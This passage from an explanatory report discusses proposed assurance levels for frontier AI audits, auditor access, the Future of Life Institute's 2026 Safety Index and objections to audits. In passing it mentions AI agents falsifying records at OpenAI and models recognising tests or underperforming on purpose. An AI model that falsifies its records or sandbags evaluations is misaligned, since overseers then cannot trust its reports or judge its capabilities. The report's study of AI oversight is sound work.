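Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, because the best existing reviews had already reached it. They count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They also mention OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Outside experts read drafts of the company's risk assessment, which covered attempts to make the model more dangerous through further training, and sent back criticisms and recommendations.

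The proposal recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. New dangers are likely to appear in the most capable systems first, and at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. As an illustration, the proposal suggests that "the most advanced" could mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It does not recommend AAL-3 yet, and it warns that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

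The recommendation is sensible if the main danger is error. Anthropic made an inaccurate statement about its training, and its bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats. Both look like mistakes, and auditors with logs and time could find others like them. But lies are harder to discover than mistakes, so developers may be less honest than the known cases suggest. A clean audit at either recommended level should do little to reassure someone who suspects a developer of lying.

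### What each kind of access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued for deeper access in a 2024 conference paper that Brundage and colleagues cite, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. Stephen Casper also helped write the 2026 proposal, so the two papers are not independent.

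| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Find dangerous behaviour that the right question brings out |
| Grey-box | Also its written reasoning, the probabilities behind its words or some of its internal activity | Look for signs that it recognised a test or underperformed on purpose |
| White-box | Also all internal activity, the weights and the design of the model | Study its internal workings directly and alter them |
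| Outside-the-box | Training data and records, source code, logs, company documents, versions without safeguards | Check how the company built, tested and used the model |

A query can prove that a model is capable of something harmful, but a failed search for harmful behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is not. The worst answer an auditor gets is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. To estimate an upper bound, the auditor needs at least a version without safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed.

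Even simple query access can be limited or unreliable. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have limited evaluators to very few queries at a time, updated models halfway through a test, and switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. After such a change, an evaluator may publish results for a model that is not quite the one she meant to test.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the general argument, most clearly for outside-the-box access. METR corrected Anthropic's account of its training by asking for the evidence behind a written answer, and investigators discovered agents' falsified records at OpenAI only after receiving more transcripts. Neither discovery required the model's weights. The best evidence for white-box access comes from the evaluation awareness experiments that altered a model's internal signals, which isn't possible through questions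 alone. Relative to the burden on the company, though, access to logs and staff may well reveal more than access to weights.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's written reasoning. But by June 2026, METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A broad review from public information

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows what reviewers can learn without special access. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. In July 2026 it published grades for nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

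| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers considered | Best grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders tested the model before release | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety tests; military use | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether thresholds are measurable | B- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | F |
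| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection of whistleblowers | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions | B+ | D- |

The institute's staff collected company documents, test scores and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven specialists in AI research and governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered. One of them, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the proposal for assurance levels. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

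Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

This kind of review is good at showing how companies' statements have changed. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This finding was the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and readers can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

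The panel could also raise matters that no company had made promises about. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The panel could also grade companies without their agreement, as it did with DeepSeek and Mistral, which ignored the survey, whereas an auditor needs the company to let her in.

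The panel could not test what companies said about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A low grade therefore partly reflects how little a company discloses, and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

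The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters and OpenAI's first internal warning about its agents, in late May, show how much a review based on public evidence can miss. Both came before the panel's evidence cutoff on 3 June, but neither was public, so the reviewers could not consider them. They did notice that OpenAI had finished some outside testing only after staff were widely using a model. This was a useful warning about internal use, but nobody could have learned about the agents from it.

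The letters also look more precise than they are. The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, while the report's text says C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the institute seems to round down, so the C is probably right, but OpenAI missed the higher grade by only 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, three of them would have closed the gap by giving OpenAI a C+ instead of a C in that domain. Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential. The institute also added two indicators and a new panel member, which makes small changes since the last edition harder to interpret.

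### Objections to the assurance levels

The proposed audits would gather far better evidence than the Index, but they would cost more. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the lowest may be too low. METR used about $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which took six days on site, although using AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts is unusually expensive. Even so, a large developer should be able to afford the fee. A $600,000 audit would cost 0.12% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold at which Illinois will require audits. The burden is heavier for a start-up, which might decide not to launch a product. Brundage and colleagues answer that the level of assurance should depend on the risk, and that automation could make audits cheaper, although auditors may need to spend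 the savings on more testing.

A more serious objection is that every auditor with access to a model's weights or training methods gives thieves another target, and at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or divide it so that nobody sees all of it. Software can also let an auditor test a model while keeping the tests secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

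Another suggestion is for an AI system to summarise documents and leave out the secrets. This protects the company, but the auditor has to trust the summary. The AI agents that analysed transcripts for METR made errors that took people some time to notice. A developer could also use security as an excuse to keep auditors away from something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors can, with an arbitrator to settle disputes.

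There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI safety. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. METR may have grown since, but the six employees it has placed at Anthropic would be more than a tenth of even a staff of 50. Brundage and colleagues propose pairing specialists with large accounting or law firms, training academics to do part of the work, and setting up an accreditation system. These steps would take time, and they accept that a surge in demand could lead to hurried, poor audits.

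The lack of agreed standards is harder to fix by hiring. Even if an auditor with complete access establishes beyond doubt that a company meets its standards, those standards may be weak. Most laws on frontier AI require developers to have a safety policy but do little to specify how strict it should be. Brundage and colleagues propose lasting general goals, methods that change with the technology, and a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials. But the PCAOB inspects audits of accounts that companies prepare under long-established rules. Its AI counterpart would have to judge audits while experts still disagree about what a safe developer does, and governments would have to pass laws to give it real power.

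### When a level looks like a safety rating

An assurance level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Suppose one company has an AAL-3 audit that found three serious faults, and its rival has an AAL-1 audit that found none. The rival may have as many faults or more, since its auditor was much less likely to find them. Many customers would still prefer the company with no reported faults, while others might assume that "level 3" means three times as safe.

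Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, assurance level and conclusions separately. They know this may not be enough, since many people still believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud. The process they propose could add to the confusion, because companies may fix problems before the auditor publishes. If they do, most published audits at high levels will be favourable, and readers will start to treat a high level as a favourable finding.

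The levels also don't determine how much the public learns. In the earlier model, deeper access raises coverage and the detection rate, but the disclosure rate depends on what the auditor may publish. Under the proposal, the company's board gets the full report, and the company can publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Such a summary would have helped readers of Facebook's redacted assessments, but they would still have had to take the details on trust.

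### Trying the levels in practice

Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute planned pilot audits and that its goal was to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning it would try to show that such audits can be done and leave others to do them in large numbers.

METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 fits the scale awkwardly. Its length, interviews and use of internal data resemble AAL-2, but METR examined only the acceleration of AI research, and an AAL-2 audit is supposed to look at a company's safety practices more widely. Labelling the review AAL-2 would therefore make it sound broader than it was, while AAL-1 would understate how much METR saw. A separate rating for scope would describe the review better than any single number.
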